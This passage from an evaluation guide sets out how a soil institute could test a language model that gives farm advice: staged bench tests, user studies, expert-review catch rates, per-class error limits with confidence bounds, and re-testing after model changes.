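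*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) tested personalised energy-saving messages in student dormitories in Beijing. It took its main results from electricity meters and hot-water bills rather than from students' own reports. A soil institute could similarly look at lime deliveries. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) ran a seven-week nutrition trial with only 26 to 28 people in each group, and the researchers had to retrain the counselling model during the trial. Retraining makes it unclear which version of a model a result describes, so an institute should freeze its model for the length of a trial.

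### Rubrics written by practitioners

User trials are expensive, so medical researchers have also built tests in which doctors write the cases and the rubrics. The best known is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, which grades replies in realistic health conversations. Its successor, HealthBench Professional, covers the work of clinicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 without it, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

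OpenAI built the test, ran its own models on it, and deliberately included more of the hardest conversations. The doctors' low score also needs careful interpretation. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), doctors answered 285 Chinese medical cases, each with a rubric of 30 points, and other doctors judged that the answers met only 34% of the points on average. A doctor may settle the matter in three sentences, while a model writes a page that touches on most of the rubric. The longer answer may score higher without leading to a better decision, and it gives the reader more to misread.

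Zheng and colleagues used the doctors' average, about 10 points out of 30, as a threshold for grading models. An answer that meets *s* points receives

credit = max(0, *s* − 9)/21

so 9 points earn nothing, 10 earn 1/21 and all 30 earn full credit. This prevents a model from building up a good score through scattered, partly correct answers. The 11 models they tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the points but earned only 17.8% to 32.9% of the credit. Zheng and colleagues stress that the threshold isn't a safety limit, and their rubrics mark no points as critical.

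*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people chose its points and weights without clearly justifying each one or formally linking them to the strength of the medical evidence. *GAPS* derives its own rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, which makes them easier to trace but also means they will repeat any mistakes in the guidelines.

### Watching scientists work with a model

Argonne National Laboratory has developed two ways to study scientists as they use a model. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a laboratory-style experiment in which an expert chose a research problem and put the same series of prompts to several models. The expert graded each reply from A (the level of an experienced human researcher) to F. The first three experiments took about 20 hours and 100 prompts.

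This method shows where in a piece of work a model fails. One expert asked the models to rediscover the design of a recently published computing system. One model just found the paper through web search, two others invented references, and several gave generic answers that missed the central idea. Repeating an experiment can also show progress. GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the central idea, and the newer o1-preview needed one. But o1-preview had special instructions for scientific work, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone.

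In a field-style experiment, researchers bring their own problems and nobody guides them. Argonne collected 180 conversations in a one-day session. Of the researchers, 59% said that the model noticeably or significantly improved their productivity, and half rated its solutions as strong or exceptional. A judge model assessed 125 of the conversations for scientific skills. Cappello and colleagues caution that people still need to check the judge's findings. They also suggest watching users' behaviour for signs of trouble, such as rephrasing a question or giving up.

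Neither method measures whether a model leads to better decisions. The experts in the laboratory-style experiments could recognise a bad answer, but farmers often can't. The field-style session had no comparison group, and its ratings reflect the researchers' impressions. Watching users' behaviour for signs of trouble also misses the most dangerous case, because someone who believes a confidently stated error has no reason to rephrase the question.

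### A staged protocol

The soil institute needs to order these tests so that the inexpensive ones can rule out a bad model before anyone relies on it. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework offers a general structure. An organisation puts its system through "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to what it wants to measure. For the institute, an event could be a trial with advisers, and a block could be the rate of harmful decisions. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's four stages: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate.

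In the last stage, the institute questions its results before relying on them. Marks, a risk consultant, suggests asking what the evaluation did not test. The draft contains no standard list of required tests, so the institute has to choose its own tests and limits. The following protocol is one way to choose them. A "class" is a group of questions with similar consequences, and the institute sets a maximum rate of serious errors for each class before the first stage.

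| Stage | What it adds | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed bench test | Error rates on real questions | Even the lower confidence limit for serious errors is above the maximum |
| 2. Blind comparison with advisers' answers | The error rate of the human alternative | The model makes significantly more serious errors than the advisers |
| 3. Simulated consultations | Missing information and pushback | The model recommends an action without a critical fact, or drops a correct warning, more often than the maximum allows |
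| 4. Randomised user study | The decisions people make | The results can't rule out that the model causes more harmful decisions than the usual sources, by a margin fixed in advance |
| 5. Silent running | Current enquiries, with no risk to users | The model makes a serious error within the planned number of enquiries |
| 6. Limited release with audits | What users do over time | An audit finds a serious error; the institute suspends that kind of question until it knows the cause |

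The institute applies each rule separately to each class, so a model can fail on lime rates and still go forward on simpler questions. A bench test is inconclusive when the maximum lies between the lower and upper confidence limits. The institute can then run a larger test on new questions, with the number fixed in advance.

In the second stage, advisers should answer with the time and sources they have on an ordinary working day. Graders should count serious errors and missing warnings rather than rubric points, since the medical results suggest that points favour long answers.

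In the simulated consultations, a person or a language model plays a farmer who knows all about the field but reveals each fact only when asked. The farmer objects to some correct answers, for example by replying to the advice that a peat meadow needs no lime that a neighbour always spreads 7 tonnes. In other conversations the farmer's objection is right, so a model can't pass by always sticking to its first answer. The results can justify rejecting a model but not approving it, because the simulated conversations in the Oxford study failed to predict how real people would fare.

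During silent running, the model answers real enquiries, but only the institute sees its answers. Staff compare them with the advisers' answers and should send every disagreement to a third expert. They should also send a random sample of the agreements, because the model and the adviser may both be using the old sulphur rate.

The audits in the last stage should include answers that no detector has flagged. If 2% of answers contain a serious error, a random audit of 50 has a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The auditors should also phone some of the users to find out what the farmer spread, since a correct answer in the log doesn't show this.

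### Designing the user study

The user study needs three groups: one with no aid, one with its usual sources, and one with the model and those same sources. The third group keeps its sources because advisers will still use their handbooks when they get a model. If the second and third groups make equally good decisions, comparing them with the first shows whether both forms of aid helped or neither did. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until 22 February 2027, deals with "uplift", the improvement in what people can do with an AI system's help.

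Each case should give participants what an adviser would find on a farm, such as a soil report, photographs and remarks from the farmer, a few of them irrelevant. It should not contain a ready-made question for the model, because choosing what to tell the model is part of the test. Before the study, experts decide which actions would be right, harmless or harmful in each case. Graders then score each decision without knowing the participant's group.

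Suppose advisers with their usual sources choose the right action in 60% of cases, and the institute wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. Each group then needs

2.8² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)/0.1² ≈ 353 decisions.

If each adviser decides five cases and the correlation between results from the same adviser is 0.1, the requirement rises by a factor of 1.4 to about 494 decisions, or 99 advisers, in each group. Few regions have so many. The institute can reduce the number by having every adviser work under all three conditions, with different cases and in random order, which removes the differences between strong and weak advisers from the comparison. The cases should also cover different topics, or an adviser could learn the answer from the model and use it in a later unaided case.

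Experts can use the conversations to explain the bad decisions. They should sort the decisions by whether the adviser left out a fact, the model gave a wrong answer to a complete question, or the adviser misread a correct answer. If most failures come from missing facts, having advisers first enter the soil and land use on a form may help more than a better model. The institute would then have to test the model with the form.

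### Is expert review a safeguard?

Many institutions would skip some of these stages and instead have an expert approve every answer. An expert may know the farm, can phone the farmer and will notice some errors that no test was designed to catch. But experts also miss errors, particularly in fluent, confidently worded answers.

The effect can be large. Suppose a reviewer never rejects a correct answer and rejects eight of every nine ordinary errors the soil models make, but only half of the errors they make with 95% confidence.

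| | Specialised model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 110 | 120 |
| Ordinary errors missed | 6 of 54 | 8 of 72 |
| Confident errors missed | 18 of 36 | 4 of 8 |
| Wrong answers among those approved | 24 of 134 (18%) | 12 of 132 (9%) |

Review removes most of the errors in this example, but nearly one in five of the specialised model's approved answers is still wrong. Approval may also make the wrong answers more dangerous, because farmers will trust them more.

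Reviewers' verdicts can also make a model look better than it is. Before OpenAI launched its product for clinicians, doctors tried 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, The Decoder reports. They considered about 28 responses faulty. If they noticed only half of the faults, the true number would be about 56, and the published percentage doesn't show how many they missed. Reviewers also can't always reach a verdict. In the ARIA pilot, NIST's annotators had to judge whether a chatbot had broken its rules, and in 111 of 964 assessments they answered that they couldn't tell.

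The institute can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding answers with known errors to their queue, including some that sound very certain. It must remove these answers before they reach a farmer. If a reviewer catches 24 of 30, the catch rate is 80%, with an interval of 63% to 90%. The planted errors also keep reviewers alert, since someone who has just approved 50 good answers may read the next less carefully. For questions with serious consequences, reviewers should write down their own recommendation before they see the model's, and check any figure against its source.

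This kind of review takes time that many services don't have. Singh and colleagues note that in many developing regions, each farm adviser serves more than 1,000 farmers. If each farmer asked one question a month, an adviser would have to review about 50 answers every working day. At five minutes each, that would take more than four hours a day. Full review is therefore realistic mainly for a small class of questions, and the reliability of the other answers depends on the model's error rate.

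### From results to permissions

To decide from its results what to allow, the soil institute first sorts questions by the worst likely consequence of a wrong answer. It then sets a maximum serious-error rate for each class, starting from the error rate of the advice people get now. Multiplying a rate by the number of enquiries helps the institute judge whether that rate is acceptable. With 5,000 enquiries a year about lime and fertiliser, a rate of 2% would mean 100 farms with a lower yield.

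The institute must then compare this maximum with the upper confidence limit, not the observed rate. If the model makes no errors on *n* questions, the upper limit is still about 3/*n*, as the earlier section on error bars showed. Suppose the experts sort the 200 questions and the specialised model's errors as follows. A serious error is one that would cause the harm described for its class, and the upper limits are one-sided 95% limits for independent questions.

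| Consequence of a wrong answer | Maximum rate | Questions | Right answers | Serious errors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: a noticeable but small cost | 10% | 80 | 52 | 1 (1%) | 6% |
| Seasonal: a lower yield this year | 2% | 90 | 44 | 9 (10%) | 17% |
| Lasting: harm to people or animals, or years of damage to land | 0.1% | 30 | 14 | 2 (7%) | 20% |

The specialised model clearly fails for unsupervised advice on the seasonal and lasting questions, because even the lower limits on its error rates, about 5% and 1%, are above the maximums. Expert review would not make it pass either. If reviewers missed half of the nine seasonal errors, four or five would remain, or about 5% of the answers.

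The model meets the limit on minor questions. Allowing for a correlation of 0.3 between the two questions from each report raises the upper limit only to about 7%. But the model got 28 of the 80 questions wrong, and even harmless mistakes waste people's time. The institute can move these questions on to the comparison with advisers, but it has no reason yet to offer the answers to farmers.

Two narrower uses are already reasonable, because they don't depend on the model's advice being right. Advisers can use the model to suggest which reports to read, as long as they base their advice on the reports themselves. They can also use it to explain a lime rate. The adviser enters the soil and land use, a program calculates the rate from the printed table, and the program blocks any reply from the model that contains a different rate. For both uses, the institute should check that the model saves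 time compared with an ordinary search or the table alone. The base model may do both jobs just as well.

For seasonal questions, testing the same specialised model again would be pointless. To support a limit of 2%, it would have to answer 149 questions without a serious error, and if its true error rate is 10%, the chance of that is less than one in a million. The base model with a document search is a better candidate because it made far fewer confident errors. The institute should test it on 149 new questions, each from a different report, and continue to the user study if it makes no serious error.

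To support a limit of 0.1% for the lasting questions, the model would have to answer 2,995 of them without a serious error, and a test of that size would cost too much. Keeping these questions away from the model is more practical. A filter can recognise topics such as copper for sheep and refer the farmer to a vet. If the filter catches all of 598 test enquiries on such topics, the upper limit for its miss rate is 0.5%. At that rate, even if 20% of the answers to missed enquiries contained a serious error, only 0.1% of all enquiries in this class would lead to one. Staff can label these test enquiries by topic without grading any advice. The filter should have its own test, with enquiries in farmers' wording, because someone may mention a sick ewe without using the word "copper".

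### What voids a result, and how to re-test cheaply

A permission applies to the whole system the institute tested, including the model, its instructions and its documents, and to the people who used it. If any of these changes, part of the evidence is no longer valid.

| Change | What the institute can keep | What it must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Questions, reference answers and rubrics | Bench test, judge and detector checks, simulated consultations, and a small user study |
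| New instructions | The same | Bench test and simulated consultations |
| New or updated documents for the search | Results on unaffected topics, after a spot check | Bench test on affected topics, and some questions that no document answers |
| New user group | Grades for the same questions, reweighted to match the new group's enquiries | Sampling of enquiries, and the user study |
| Changed science | Results on unaffected topics | Reference answers, and grading of every question they affect |

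A result may not hold for a new group of users, even if the model stays the same. For example, a study with farm advisers does not show that farmers would make good decisions with the same model, because farmers may not know which facts to give it.

Re-testing takes less of the experts' time if they grade only the answers that have changed. The institute runs the old and new versions on the same 200 questions, and a program flags every answer with a different number, unit or product name. A judge model checks for other differences in the advice. If 30 answers have changed, the experts grade those 30 and keep their old grades for the other 170. They should also read a random sample of the 170, in case the judge model failed to detect a change. Running the old version twice shows how many answers change by chance.

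This comparison shows whether the new version does better or worse on the old questions. Repeated use spoils those questions, so the comparison can't support a new permission for long. The institute should write some new questions for every re-test and gradually replace the old ones. For a class with a strict limit, the institute needs a full set of new questions after any change to the model.

A company may update a model without warning or changing its name, or a search may suddenly start to return a revised guide. To detect such changes, the institute can ask the system the same few dozen questions every week and have a program compare the answers with earlier ones. A sudden rise in the number of changed answers should trigger a re-test. These weekly questions can't be part of the sealed test.
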